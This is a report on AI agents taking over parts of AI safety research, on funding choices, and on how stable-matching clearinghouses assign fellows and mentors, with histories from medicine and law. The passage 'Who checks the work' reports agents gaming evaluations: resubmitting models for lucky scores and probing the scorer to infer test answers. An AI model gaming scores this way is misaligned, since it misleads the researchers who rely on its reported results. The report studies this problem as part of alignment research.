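OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that until June 2026, agents in the company's research organisation ran for fewer total hours than people worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 times as many hours as people worked. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at public prices, and the top tenth more than $7,000. OpenAI believes it now has an "automated research intern" that can finish well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

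An agent may produce much less in an hour than a person does. People also still steer the agents. They stepped in at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully, and they rarely used agents for high-level planning.

### Replacing juniors or helping them

Take the imaginary field again, with its 40 seniors, 120 supervised juniors and money for 40 more salaries than it can use.

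Suppose agents can do everything juniors do for a tenth of a salary each, but seniors take just as long to check their work. The field can then replace its 120 juniors with 120 agents and get the same research for 52 salaries. Adding one more senior with three agents still adds four researchers' worth of work, but costs 1.3 salaries instead of four. Juniors lose their jobs, money becomes less scarce, and hiring people with good judgement becomes much better value.

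Suppose instead that AI helps juniors by fixing their bugs and explaining methods, so that each senior can supervise five juniors rather than three. The field could then supervise 200 juniors but fund only 160, so the constraint would be funding rather than mentorship.

The two cases also affect matching differently. If each senior directs a team of agents, a badly chosen senior wastes more resources, so employers will rely even more on people they already know. If juniors need less supervision, a weak hire takes up less of seniors' time, so employers can more easily hire people they don't know.

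### What employers ask for

The hiring managers whom MATS interviewed in late 2025 mostly described AI replacing people, and they expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years. They also found that senior engineers got far more out of AI tools than juniors did, because senior engineers noticed and corrected badly designed code. Juniors often accepted whatever the AI produced, and somebody had to rewrite it later. In a comment on the findings, the interviewer added that the AI companies still wanted people to run experiments, but increasingly wanted people with "extreme research taste", meaning a good sense of which experiments are worth running.

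The researcher David Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, expected the change to come sooner. In March 2026 he sorted alignment research into four kinds of task:

| Kind of task | Example | Forecast from March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying out a clear specification | Running a standard set of tests on a new model | Almost fully automated in 6 to 12 months |
| Open-ended technical work | Designing a new test for sycophancy | Progress, but slower in theory than in experiments |
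| Making a vague worry precise | Defining "deceptive alignment" well enough to test for it | Perhaps twice as fast with AI, with no big jump within 18 months |
| Strategic judgement | Choosing what the field should work on | Last to be automated |

Africa concluded that funders should stop paying for the first kind of work and instead pay for researchers with good taste and the tools to make use of them. His forecast for that first kind may be slightly too fast, given how often OpenAI's staff still had to step in during the summer.

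At least one large new employer is hiring on similar assumptions. Sequent, since renamed Resolution, announced that it would invest heavily in automation and did not plan to recruit people who still needed substantial mentorship, though it admitted that this might reduce their opportunities. In BlueDot Impact's *We asked AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, more than ten hiring managers said they wanted people who could lead work independently and "hit the ground running". But employers wanted such people before AI agents could do research, so this preference is weak evidence of a change. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) predicts more demand for experienced managers who can oversee what AI produces.

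Fellowships have not cut back, and MATS still tests many applicants on coding. But MATS now budgets more for each fellow's computing than for their stipend. The computing budget is about $400 per working day, not far below what OpenAI's median researcher spends on AI, although fellows may also need it to rent chips.

### Agents against human researchers

In spring 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine Claude agents the open alignment problem of how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). The problem resembles that of people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached 0.23, while the agents reached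 0.97 in five days.

The agents worked for 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour. Two people working eight hours a day for seven days put in 112 hours, which would cost about $17,000 at $150 an hour. The agents achieved far more for roughly the same money but needed seven times as many hours. They were also free to invent methods, while the people only tuned existing ones.

The agents' ideas had mixed results in other settings. Import AI (2026) reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics problems and 0.47 on coding, which was still double the human result. When the team tried another of the top ideas on a full-sized Claude model with Anthropic's own training systems, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

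In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested how well AI agents could reduce ten common faults in AI models, such as deception and sycophancy. For each fault, five agents spent up to 48 hours proposing training methods, trying them on a small model and building on one another's results. The team also paid 28 researchers, who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety, to spend up to eight hours each devising a method. These researchers submitted ideas for seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on each.

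This comparison favours the agents because they had about 150 scored attempts at each fault, while people submitted about four ideas per fault and could not revise them. If the quality of human and AI ideas followed the same bell curve, the best of 150 would still beat the best of four by about 1.6 standard deviations. But agents can make many attempts because they are cheap. At $4 an hour each, five agents cost $960 for the full 48 hours, excluding chips, while one person cost $1,200 for eight hours.

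Chen and colleagues found that agents did about equally well in 30 runs that started from a researcher's idea and 30 in which they chose their own direction. This weakens the case that experienced researchers will become more valuable. Wen and colleagues had found that agents did better when each started from a different broad direction, so some guidance may help, but it need not come from a senior researcher. On problems like these, the scarce human contribution is building a good test. Wen and colleagues likewise think the main bottleneck is shifting from proposing and running experiments to designing evaluations.

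Anthropic Fellows did part of the work on both projects. A fellow who directs agents through 1,601 methods, as in the later study, has a job closer to a research lead's than a junior researcher's. This is some evidence that AI can help newcomers as well as replace them, although these fellows also had experienced colleagues at Anthropic.

### Who checks the work

Agents cheated in both experiments. Chen and colleagues detected cheating in 2.4 per cent of attempts. In most of these, agents resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. In the earlier study, some agents worked out the correct answers to test questions by changing one answer at a time and checking the score each time. None of the researchers had predicted the tricks the agents would use.

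Even so, Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and checking the agents' methods than they would have needed to invent them. If that were true of all alignment research, each senior researcher could direct many agents. But these problems came with a way to score solutions, which much of alignment research lacks.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that the most important judgements are hard to check. For example, researchers can't safely give a very capable model the chance to cause a disaster to see whether it would misbehave. They have to test something easier and then judge how much the result means. Training agents to win people's approval makes checking harder, because the remaining mistakes are the ones reviewers tend to miss.

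Using more agents to check the work may not help much, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each reviewer has a 20 per cent chance of missing a serious flaw. Ten reviewers who make mistakes independently would all miss it about once in ten million cases, but ten copies that always miss the same flaws would all miss it in 20 per cent of cases. Human reviewers share blind spots too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to share more.

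Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful about part of the problem, arguing in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that much alignment research looks like normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. He expects conceptual work to be harder to check, but thinks automated experiments could help test it.

Progress isn't always fast, even when results are easy to score. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) examined public discoveries up to August and found a sharp acceleration in finding software vulnerabilities, but no dramatic acceleration in finding optimisations, which are also fairly easy to score.

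Geoffrey Irving and Jacob Pfau, two of the four people who wrote the warning about automated alignment, later helped found Resolution. They are betting that mathematical theory will provide a second way to check agents' work, in addition to experiments. Resolution is not confident that this will work in time.

### Computing power and access to models

If agents do more of the research, computing power could become a constraint alongside people, money and matching. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Compute Cluster* page, many researchers outside industry can't do advanced safety work because running large models costs too much. The centre lets them use 80 chips for free. But this is mostly a shortage of funds, since money buys computing power.

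Access to the strongest models is a separate problem, because AI companies decide who gets it. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) found that some outside testers had only days to study a model before its release, down from weeks. They often shared a single connection with a usage limit, so they could not run more tests just by spending more money. Companies give this access voluntarily, and a former METR researcher told Axios that testers have to stay on the companies' good side.

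Outsiders also work with weaker models than company staff do. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, used a METR chart to estimate that Anthropic's internal models were about five points ahead of its public ones on a capability index between February and September 2026. The gap may widen. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays an Axios report that employees of Anthropic and OpenAI are debating whether to keep their most capable future models for internal use only.

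Some experiments are possible only inside a company, because nonprofits lack access to its unreleased models. Chen and colleagues also had a Claude model devise training data for an unfinished, unreleased version of a slightly stronger Anthropic model. In 60 hours it raised the stronger model's score on an alignment audit to 65 per cent, close to the 72 per cent that Anthropic's full training achieved.

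Money can indirectly help groups get access to companies' best models by paying for security, since companies may refuse to share those models with groups whose security is weak. Sequent gave this as a reason to build one large organisation that could spread the cost of good security over many projects. Smaller groups and independent researchers would find good security harder to afford.

Inside the companies, safety teams compete for computing with other researchers and with customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models how computing is divided among these uses. In a scenario where development at full speed has a 75 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, moving computing from customers to safety research early on cuts the chance to 51 per cent. That result depends on how quickly extra computing produces useful safety knowledge, which the experiments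 with agents have only begun to measure.

### Where to spend the next million dollars

At MATS's rates, a million dollars pays for 23 fellows for twelve weeks each, or 5.3 years of work in total. For a year, it could instead pay for about three experienced researchers at $300,000 each, or about 23 AI agents working full-time hours at $22 an hour.

Suppose a fellow, a senior and an agent each do the same amount of work in a year, a senior can supervise three fellows, and the existing seniors are fully occupied. The table shows how many extra years of work a million dollars would buy.

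| What AI does | Fellows alone | Seniors with full teams | Computing alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 4.6 | 0 |
| Helps fellows, so a senior can supervise five | 5.3 | 4.9 | 0 |
| Replaces fellows, but needs as much checking | 0 | 9.3 | 0 |
| Replaces fellows and needs a tenth of the checking | 5.3 | 19.1 | 22.7 |

The best choice depends mainly on how much of a senior's time an agent takes up. If an agent takes as much as a fellow does, the money should go to seniors, each with three agents. If it takes a tenth as much, the money should go to computing until the existing seniors have no time left, which would cost about $53 million in a field with 40 seniors. After that, it should go to more seniors, each with 30 agents.

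It is a guess that an agent does as much work as a fellow. If it did only half as much, a million dollars spent on seniors with three agents each would still buy 5.8 years of work, more than any option without AI. A more serious problem is that the table counts every senior hire as new to the field, when many would come from other safety groups, whereas renting computing takes nobody away from other safety work.

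The table also leaves out what fellows do later, such as becoming mentors. Under the earlier guesses, the number of mentors grows by 19 per cent a year. If funders halved the number of fellows per mentor, growth would fall to 10 per cent. Even if AI tools also cut the time it takes to become a mentor from three years to one, growth would recover only to 13 per cent. But fellows may become mentors too late to help. If there is a 20 per cent chance each year that it becomes too late for research to matter, a fellow who needs three years to become a mentor has only about an even chance of doing so in time.

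In *There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety*, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, proposes that funders find out in stages how much computing a team can use well. They would start with about $2 million for staff and $3 million for computing. If more computing clearly produces more safety, the next grant would be $4 million and $10 million, and the one after that $8 million and $100 million. Spending on computing would rise from $1.50 to $12.50 for every dollar spent on staff. OpenAI's median researcher uses about $150,000 of AI a year, or 50 cents for each dollar of a post costing $300,000. A researcher at the 90th percentile uses almost $6 for each dollar. Hobbhahn's last stage would need about twice that, so it makes sense to require results before paying for it.

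Large grants for computing would also change the debate about money. Hobbhahn thinks funders should aim to give $1 billion to $50 billion a year, and the upper end of that range is far more than the current $1.8 billion. Such grants also need few grantmakers. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the funder confirmed the award six weeks after the first conversation, and $52 million of it depends on successful hiring and on how much computing the group needs.

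In late 2026, there is a good case for spending the next million on computing if a team has a reliable test, access to a suitable model and a senior researcher with time to check the results. If any of these is missing, paying for someone who can design the test would probably do more.

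## How a central clearinghouse matches two sides

No matter how much research AI agents take over, fellows and mentors will still have to choose each other. Each fellowship now makes offers without knowing which candidates will accept. This explains how MATS made more offers than it had places in 2026 and was still short of fellows in May.

*College Admissions and the Stability of Marriage* (Gale and Shapley, 1962) described the same problem at colleges. A college with 100 places had to make more than 100 offers because some students would go elsewhere. It didn't know where else they had applied, which college they liked best or which other colleges would admit them. A student with an offer from one college and a place on the waiting list of a better one had to decide whether to risk waiting.

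Deferred acceptance works through a clearinghouse, a central body that collects a ranked list from everyone on both sides and computes who goes where. The goal is a stable matching, in which no candidate and employer would both rather have each other than what the matching gives them. Stability matters because a pair who did prefer each other could ignore the clearinghouse and make their own arrangement.

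### Four fellows and three mentors

Suppose Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev want fellowships. Ito has two places, and Khan and Lund have one each. Everyone would rather have any match on their list than none.

| Fellow | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Khan | Ito | Lund |
| Ben | Ito | Khan | Lund |
| Chloe | Ito | Lund | Khan |
| Dev | Khan | Ito | Lund |

| Mentor | Places | Ranking of fellows, best first |
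|---|---|---|
| Ito | 2 | Ana, Dev, Ben, Chloe |
| Khan | 1 | Ben, Ana, Dev, Chloe |
| Lund | 1 | Dev, Chloe, Ana, Ben |

Each fellow applies to their first choice. Each mentor provisionally holds the best applicants they have room for and rejects the rest. Rejected fellows apply to the next mentor on their list, who compares them with the people already on hold. When no rejected fellow has another mentor to try, the mentors accept everyone they are holding. In practice, a computer does all this from the lists.

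| Round | Applications | Ito holds | Khan holds | Lund holds | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana and Dev to Khan; Ben and Chloe to Ito | Ben, Chloe | Ana | nobody | Dev |
| 2 | Dev to Ito | Dev, Ben | Ana | nobody | Chloe |
| 3 | Chloe to Lund | Dev, Ben | Ana | Chloe | nobody |

Ana goes to Khan, Ben and Dev go to Ito, and Chloe goes to Lund. This match is stable because no fellow and mentor would both rather be matched with each other. Ana and Ben have their first choices. Dev would prefer Khan, but Khan prefers Ana. Chloe would prefer Ito, but Ito prefers both Dev and Ben.

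The result would be unstable if mentors had to accept people immediately. Ito would have taken Ben and Chloe in the first round, leaving Dev with Lund, even though Dev preferred Ito to Lund and Ito preferred Dev to at least one of Ben and Chloe. Dev would have done better to apply to Ito first, so he would have needed to guess his chances with Khan before applying.

### When the mentors make the offers

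The procedure also works with mentors making the offers and fellows holding the best one they have. On the same lists, Ito makes offers to Ana and Dev, Khan to Ben, and Lund to Dev. Dev holds Ito's offer and rejects Lund's. Lund then makes an offer to Chloe, who has no other, and the process ends.

| | Result when fellows apply | Result when mentors make offers |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Khan (1st choice) | Ito (2nd) |
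| Ben | Ito (1st) | Khan (2nd) |
| Chloe | Lund (2nd) | Lund (2nd) |
| Dev | Ito (2nd) | Ito (2nd) |
| Ito | Dev and Ben (2nd and 3rd) | Ana and Dev (1st and 2nd) |
| Khan | Ana (2nd) | Ben (1st) |
| Lund | Chloe (2nd) | Chloe (2nd) |

Ana and Ben have swapped mentors, which leaves them worse off and Ito and Khan better off. This matching is also stable because, although Ana would prefer Khan and Ben would prefer Ito, neither mentor would agree to switch.

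### What the theorems guarantee

Gale and Shapley proved that a stable matching exists for any set of preference lists. The procedure must end, because no fellow applies to the same mentor twice. If a fellow would prefer a different mentor at the end, they must already have applied to that mentor, who turned them down for fellows the mentor preferred. With 100 people on each side and one place each, the procedure takes at most 9,802 rounds, which is trivial for a computer.

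The guarantee depends on having two separate sides. Gale and Shapley describe four people who have to share two rooms. Three of them are each the first choice of one of the other two, and all three rank the fourth person last. Whoever shares with the fourth is always the first choice of someone in the other room, and those two would both rather share with each other. Pairing co-founders from a single pool could fail in the same way.

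When there are several stable matchings, every member of the side that proposes gets the best result they could have in any of them, and every member of the other side gets the worst. Someone therefore has to decide which side to favour. Gale and Shapley favoured the applicants, reasoning that colleges exist for students.

Fellows who apply also have nothing to gain by lying about their preferences, according to a theorem from the early 1980s reviewed in *Deferred Acceptance Algorithms* (Roth, 2007). Chloe loses nothing by listing Ito first, even if her chances are poor, because a rejection from Ito doesn't hurt her chances with Lund. This holds only if fellows can list every mentor they would accept. If the clearinghouse limited them to two names, they would again have to worry about wasting one on a mentor who is unlikely to accept them.

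No stable procedure can give everyone this protection. When fellows apply, Khan gets Ana but would prefer Ben. If Khan claims that only Ben is acceptable, Ana and Dev both apply to Ito, who drops Ben and Chloe, and Ben then applies to Khan. An employer with several places can also gain by hiding some of them. If Ito reports only one place, Ito gets Ana, the first choice, instead of Dev and Ben. Ito gains if Ito values Ana more than the other two together, but Chloe is left without a place.

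To use either trick, an employer needs a good idea of what everyone else has listed. Roth reports a proof that the share of employers who could gain from such tricks shrinks towards zero as a market grows, if each candidate lists only a limited number of employers. A small fellowship is less protected against these tricks, particularly if its mentors know one another well.

Every stable matching leaves the same candidates without a place and fills the same number of places with each employer. An employer with an empty place gets the same people in every stable matching. Roth studied this question because rural American hospitals could not fill their posts for new doctors, and the theorem shows that choosing a different stable matching could not help them. Similarly, a fellowship candidate who misses out when mentors make the offers would also have missed out if candidates had applied to mentors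 instead.

### One extra candidate

A fifth fellow, Eva, now joins. Khan ranks her second, behind Ben, while Ito and Lund rank her last. She prefers Khan, then Ito, then Lund.

The match that gave Ana to Khan is no longer stable, because Khan and Eva would both rather have each other. If the fellows apply, Khan holds Eva at first and rejects Ana. Ana and Dev go to Ito, who drops Ben and Chloe. Ben then applies to Khan, who drops Eva. Nobody else wants Eva, so she ends up with no place, but Ana and Ben have still lost their first choices. The result is now the same as when mentors make the offers, and it is the only stable matching.

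*Unbalanced Random Matching Markets* (Ashlagi, Kanoria and Leshno, 2017) showed that this is typical. The paper simulated markets in which everyone ranks everyone on the other side in random order. The table shows its averages for 50 employers with two places each. A rank of 1 means candidates get their first choice.

| Candidates for 100 places | Average rank of a candidate's employer if candidates propose | The same if employers propose | Candidates with more than one possible employer in a stable matching |
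|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 2% |
| 99 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 12% |
| 100 | 3.1 | 10.5 | 71% |
| 101 | 10.4 | 12.0 | 14% |
| 110 | 16.3 | 16.6 | 2% |

When there are exactly 100 candidates, they get roughly their third choice if they propose and roughly their tenth if the other side does. With 110 candidates, who proposes hardly matters, and the scarcer side gets close to what it wants either way. Even one extra candidate makes the average result much worse for candidates.

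The scarcer side's advantage depends on long lists. Kanoria, Min and Qian (2020), in *Which Random Matching Markets Exhibit a Stark Effect of Competition?*, found that with about 1,000 people on each side, the advantage is large only if people list more than about 48 names. In most real markets they list far fewer. By the paper's approximation, if the two sides are nearly equal in number and everyone lists 16 names, people on both sides get about their fourth choice on average.

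The choice of proposer also matters little when lists stay short as a market grows. According to Roth, few people in such a market have more than one possible partner in a stable matching. The choice therefore matters most in a small market with equal numbers on each side and long lists.

### What the match takes as given

Deferred acceptance does not increase the number of supervised places. In the imaginary field with 200 able juniors and 120 such places, at least 80 juniors go without one under any matching, stable or not.

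It doesn't improve anyone's judgement either. If Khan ranks Ben first because of a polished application, the procedure uses that ranking as given, so a matching can be stable even when many people are in the wrong jobs. Everyone also has to give a strict order, even among candidates they can't tell apart, and breaking ties at random can leave some people with worse matches than necessary. Roth reports an estimate that up to 6,000 of about 90,000 New York students could have moved to high schools they preferred without making any other student worse off. But no procedure that improved on the city's method in this way could also guarantee that ranking schools honestly is every student's best strategy.

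Interviews take place before the two sides submit their ranked lists. Kojima, Pathak and Roth (2013) found in *Matching with Couples* that single applicants for American psychology internships ranked an average of 7.6 programmes, mostly ones that had interviewed them. They treated those interviews as already finished, and noted that a model that included the cost of interviewing would look substantially different. Economists and computer scientists study whom to interview as a separate problem. *Distributed Interview Selection for Stable Matching in Large Random Markets* (2025), for example, studies markets where each person has only a fixed number of interviews, however many people take part. Most MATS applicants are never ranked by any stream, so a better way of combining the rankings could not help them.

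Employers normally fix pay before the match, and candidates consider it when ranking employers. Roth describes a version from 1982 in which employers make offers and raise the pay when candidates turn them down, but the usual clearinghouse does not work this way. Economists disagree about whether fixing pay in advance holds it down. In one model, it could, because an employer must offer the same amount to whoever it gets, but a later analysis found that this did not hold for employers who hire several people.

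### Couples

A stable matching may not exist if two candidates need jobs near each other. Roth gives an example that Klaus and Klijn devised in 2005, with just one couple. Here it is with invented names.

City Hospital and Lakeside each have one place. Sam and Tess, a couple, will move only if City hires Sam and Lakeside hires Tess. Uma, who is single, prefers City to Lakeside. City prefers Sam to Uma, and Lakeside prefers Uma to Tess.

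Suppose the couple get their two jobs, Sam at City and Tess at Lakeside. Lakeside prefers Uma, who has no job, to Tess, so it hires Uma instead. Sam then leaves City because Tess has no job. Uma moves to City, which she prefers, and leaves Lakeside's place empty. City would rather have Sam than Uma, and Lakeside would rather have Tess than nobody, so the couple come back. No arrangement is stable, because each one leads to another.

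This happens less often in large markets with few couples. The psychology match averaged 3,010 single applicants and 19 couples a year, and Kojima and colleagues found a stable matching in all nine years they studied. They also simulated markets in which the number of couples was the square root of the number of places. In markets with 2,000 or more places, and about 45 or more couples, a stable matching existed at least 96 per cent of the time.

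Ashlagi, Braverman and Hassidim (2010) proved in *Matching with Couples Revisited* that if the number of couples grows in proportion to the number of single candidates, the risk of having no stable matching can persist however large the market gets. They also proposed placing the single candidates first, then adding couples one at a time, and starting again with the couples in a different order if a new couple pushes out an earlier one. In a large market, this almost always produces a stable matching if the number of couples grows slightly more slowly than the number of single candidates.

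A clearinghouse can also change the number of places. Nguyen and Vohra (2018), in *Near-Feasible Stable Matchings with Couples*, proved that a stable matching always exists if each hospital can add or remove up to two places. The total number of places never falls and rises by at most four. A clearinghouse could instead accept a few pairs who would rather switch, but *Near-Feasible Stable Matchings* (2026) notes that, under standard assumptions, most versions of the problem of finding such a matching have no efficient algorithm.

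### Employers who want a balanced team

Employers cause the same difficulty when they want to hire particular people together. Suppose Ito will hire an engineer and a theorist together but won't hire either alone. Khan has one place and prefers the engineer. The engineer would rather work for Ito, and the theorist would rather work for Khan.

If Ito gets both the engineer and the theorist, the theorist leaves for Khan's empty place. Ito then no longer wants the engineer, who takes the theorist's place with Khan. The theorist is now free, so Ito can recruit both again, and the engineer is happy to return.

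Deferred acceptance works if employers treat candidates as substitutes, meaning that losing one never makes them want another less. Ito breaks this condition by having no use for the engineer without the theorist. Che, Kim and Kojima (2019) regard such preferences as common among employers, which could make them more troublesome than couples. Only 4.4 per cent of applicants in the American medical match took part as couples between 1992 and 2009, but a large share of research teams might want a mixture of skills. If so, the reassuring results about rare couples would not apply.

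Many preferences for a balanced team don't cause this problem. A mentor who will take at most one theorist can reject all but the best. Ito could offer one place for an engineer and one for a theorist, as if they belonged to two mentors, but one place might stay empty. Roth describes how the medical match lets hospitals transfer an unfilled place from one programme to another. With that rule, Ito could take a second engineer if no suitable theorist applied, but would have to be willing to run an unbalanced team.

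Some employers need more than this. Israel has had a national match for its pre-military gap-year academies since January 2018. *Matching for the Israeli "Mechinot" Gap-Year Programs* (2019) describes how the match's designers handled the academies' detailed requirements for a diverse intake.

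## What clearinghouses changed in medicine, law, teaching and the army

American hospitals were hiring too early, so they began using a clearinghouse ten years before Gale and Shapley published theirs. In the 1940s each hospital tried to make its offers a little earlier than its rivals did, until some were hiring medical students two years before graduation. Economists call this drift unravelling. Davis (2016), in *Essays on Matching, Efficiency, and Optimal Social Policy*, notes that hospitals had to choose on incomplete records, while students often had to commit before they knew all their options.

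Medical schools tried to stop the drift toward earlier offers by withholding grades and other information from hospitals until late in the degree. That made early offers less attractive, but students then used one offer to shop for a better one. *Matching Markets and Labor Monopsony* (Posner) describes how hospitals responded with exploding offers, which lapse before a candidate can learn of the alternatives. A policy of leaving offers open also failed. *The Effects of a Centralized Clearinghouse on Job Placement, Wages, and Hiring* (Niederle and Roth, 2009) explains that many offers then had deadlines at about the same time, so a hospital that was turned down at the deadline found that most other candidates had already taken jobs.

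The National Resident Matching Program (NRMP) started in 1952 with a procedure equivalent to deferred acceptance with hospitals proposing. By the 1990s it faced a crisis of confidence, partly because more married couples wanted posts in the same place, and its leaders hired Roth to redesign it. Since 1998 the procedure has worked more like deferred acceptance with applicants proposing, and it can place couples together. When Roth and Elliott Peranson tried both versions on real lists, the choice of proposer affected only about one applicant in a thousand, or about 20 a year.

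NRMP's *2026 Main Residency Match By the Numbers* (2026) gives the latest results:

| Applicants | Number who ranked programmes | Share who got a first-year post |
|---|---|---|
| Final-year students at US medical schools (MD) | 20,934 | 93.5% |
| Final-year students at US osteopathic schools (DO) | 8,503 | 93.2% |
| US citizens who trained abroad | 4,210 | 70.0% |
| Other doctors who trained abroad | 11,944 | 56.4% |
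| Everyone, including earlier US graduates | 48,050 | 79.8% |

Hospitals offered 41,126 first-year posts, so about 6,900 applicants would have missed out under any procedure. Another 2,800 missed out while the same number of posts stayed empty. In a stable match, an applicant without a post and a programme with an unfilled one cannot have ranked each other. Most of these pairs had probably never met, since programmes rank few people they haven't interviewed.

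The NRMP offers nearly all the empty posts again in a second round that week. By August, the overall fill rate was 99 per cent, up from 93.5 per cent in the match itself (NRMP, 2026). The higher figure seems to include the second round. If it does, hospitals filled more than 2,000 posts with doctors they had not ranked, or who had not ranked them, in the match a few days earlier. Even the best-known clearinghouse therefore misses some matches that both sides would accept.

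### Why stability mattered in Britain

British hospitals had the same trouble with early offers in the 1960s. A Royal Commission recommended that each region set up a clearinghouse, and the regions invented their own procedures. The procedures that happened to be stable lasted, and most of the others failed.

Newcastle's procedure multiplied the ranks that each doctor and hospital gave each other and made the matches with the lowest products first. Suppose a doctor and a hospital rank each other fourth, for a product of 16. A second doctor ranks the hospital first, and the hospital ranks that doctor 15th, for a product of 15. Because 15 is lower, the hospital is matched with the second doctor, its 15th choice. If the first doctor ends up at a hospital they ranked below fourth, that doctor and the first hospital would both have done better to make a private deal before the match.

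The regions differed in other ways too, so Roth and John Kagel compared two of the procedures in a laboratory. They set up small, otherwise identical markets and introduced Edinburgh's stable procedure in some and Newcastle's in others. Niederle and Roth report that participants adopted the Edinburgh version and kept using it, while those in the Newcastle markets continued to make deals before the match.

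### A match that collapsed and came back

A stable matching procedure isn't always enough to keep a clearinghouse running. Gastroenterologists had a stable match, lost it and later restored it, so economists can compare the same market with and without one.

These doctors take a fellowship after a residency in general internal medicine. From 1986 a match assigned them a year before the fellowship began, and it usually filled over 90 per cent of the posts. In the mid-1990s the profession decided that it was training too many people. It aimed to cut the number of fellows by 25 to 50 per cent over five years, and it lengthened the required training from two years to three. Applicants then disappeared faster than posts, as figures from Niederle and Roth (2003), in *Unraveling Reduces Mobility in a Labor Market*, show:

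| Year | Posts in the match | Applicants | Posts filled | Advertised posts withdrawn before the match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 377 | 658 | 97% | not known |
| 1995 | 337 | 433 | 89% | 4% |
| 1996 | 298 | 277 | 75% | 5% |
| 1997 | 213 | 240 | 85% | 16% |
| 1998 | 99 | 148 | 78% | 44% |
| 1999 | 14 | not known | not known | 60% |

In 1996, for the first time, the match had fewer applicants than posts, and a quarter of the posts stayed empty. The next year more programmes hired early. That left fewer candidates for the programmes that waited, which gave them a reason to hire early too, and nobody tried to run a match in 2000.

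Without a clearinghouse, gastroenterology programmes hired six months to a year earlier, and they held interviews earlier each year. In January 2005 Niederle, Roth and the gastroenterologist Deborah Proctor surveyed 154 programmes, and 64 replied. Of the 44 that gave dates for their offers, 11 had finished making them by 15 November and 12 had not begun. A fifth of programmes said that even their slowest candidate had replied within an hour. A third considered how likely a candidate was to accept before making an offer, so some good candidates may have missed offers because they seemed unlikely to accept.

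The match also changed where people worked. Niederle and Roth used records of 9,180 fellows to count how many moved to a different hospital after their residency. The share was 7.9 percentage points higher in the match years than before. After the match collapsed, the share was 9.6 points lower than in the second half of the match period. Moves between cities followed a similar pattern, though the later fall was less certain. Moves between states did not fall significantly.

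The same people had been no less mobile when they chose their residencies, so the fall in mobility after the collapse probably came from the hiring system and not from a change in who applied. But the data cover only three years after the collapse, and moving more often doesn't necessarily mean finding a better job, since a programme that hires its own resident at least knows the person well. Niederle and Roth had no measure of how much fellows learned or how well they later treated patients.

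### Why the gastroenterology match collapsed

A match seems able to work with fewer applicants than posts, though some gastroenterologists thought it needed a surplus of applicants. The match for infectious disease specialists had 0.68 to 0.92 applicants per post between 1994 and 1998, and it kept running.

McKinney, Niederle and Roth (*The collapse of a medical labor clearinghouse*, 2004) tested another explanation in a laboratory. Participants took the roles of employers and job applicants of high or low quality. A match with a high-quality partner earned about 150 points and one with a low-quality partner about 50, minus 10 or 20 points for hiring early. Participants first played 15 rounds without a clearinghouse, then 15 in which anyone who waited could use one. In the sessions with a sudden shortage, the experimenters then removed two of the four best applicants, leaving three top employers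 to compete for the remaining two.

The match collapsed only if employers learned of the shortage of applicants before applicants did. Employers tried to hire early whether or not applicants knew, but applicants who knew they were scarce more often refused and waited. Those who didn't know couldn't tell whether refusing was safe. Similarly, in 1996 programme directors could see how few applications they had received, while each applicant saw only their own. This doesn't prove that the real match failed for the same reason, but it fits the survival of the infectious disease match, where everyone knew about the shortage.

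By 2005, 50 of 60 gastroenterology programme directors thought that a match would be better than the current system if most programmes took part, but many feared that their competitors would cheat. The gastroenterology societies therefore adopted a rule that let applicants back out of an early acceptance and enter the match, so programmes could no longer secure applicants by pressing them for an early answer. In June 2006, 121 of the 154 eligible programmes took part, and the match filled 98 per cent of their posts. By the match's second year, interviews had moved back to about the same dates as in other specialties.

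According to Niederle and Roth, interviews also became more relaxed and informative once programmes could no longer make offers immediately afterwards. But less prestigious programmes that used to hire their own talented residents now risked losing them to better-known hospitals elsewhere.

### Fixed dates without a match

American law graduates compete to clerk for federal judges for one or two years. Over several decades, judges moved their hiring from the end of the three-year law degree to the beginning or middle of the second year. They repeatedly agreed on a later date, but as of 2007 their previous agreements had lasted an average of three years before failing.

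A plan that began in 2003 delayed the hiring of law clerks by about a year. But most offers still had very short deadlines, and applicants often accepted at once, even with an interview coming up with a judge they preferred. Many received only one offer. Some judges also started making offers shortly before the permitted date. The plan broke down in 2013, and a group of judges launched another in 2018. With a shared date, employers know more about candidates, but everyone then has to choose in a rush.

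Until the late 1990s, American internship programmes in clinical psychology tried to fill their places in one day, making offers by telephone between 9 a.m. and 4 p.m. Roth and his colleague Xiaolin Xing found that this was too little time, even though each call took only a few minutes. Candidates could hold an offer while hoping for a better one, and by the time they refused, the programme's next choice might have accepted a place elsewhere. Some programmes therefore started by calling candidates who had promised to accept. The psychologists switched to a computerised match in 1999.

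The harm done by early matching is easier to measure in American football than it is for most employers. Organisers of the main end-of-season games used to sign up teams with several weeks of the season left. Four weeks before the season ends, the two top-ranked teams have only a 35 per cent chance of finishing as the top two. After the organisers agreed to wait, the two best teams met more often and more people watched on television.

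### Teachers who could compare offers

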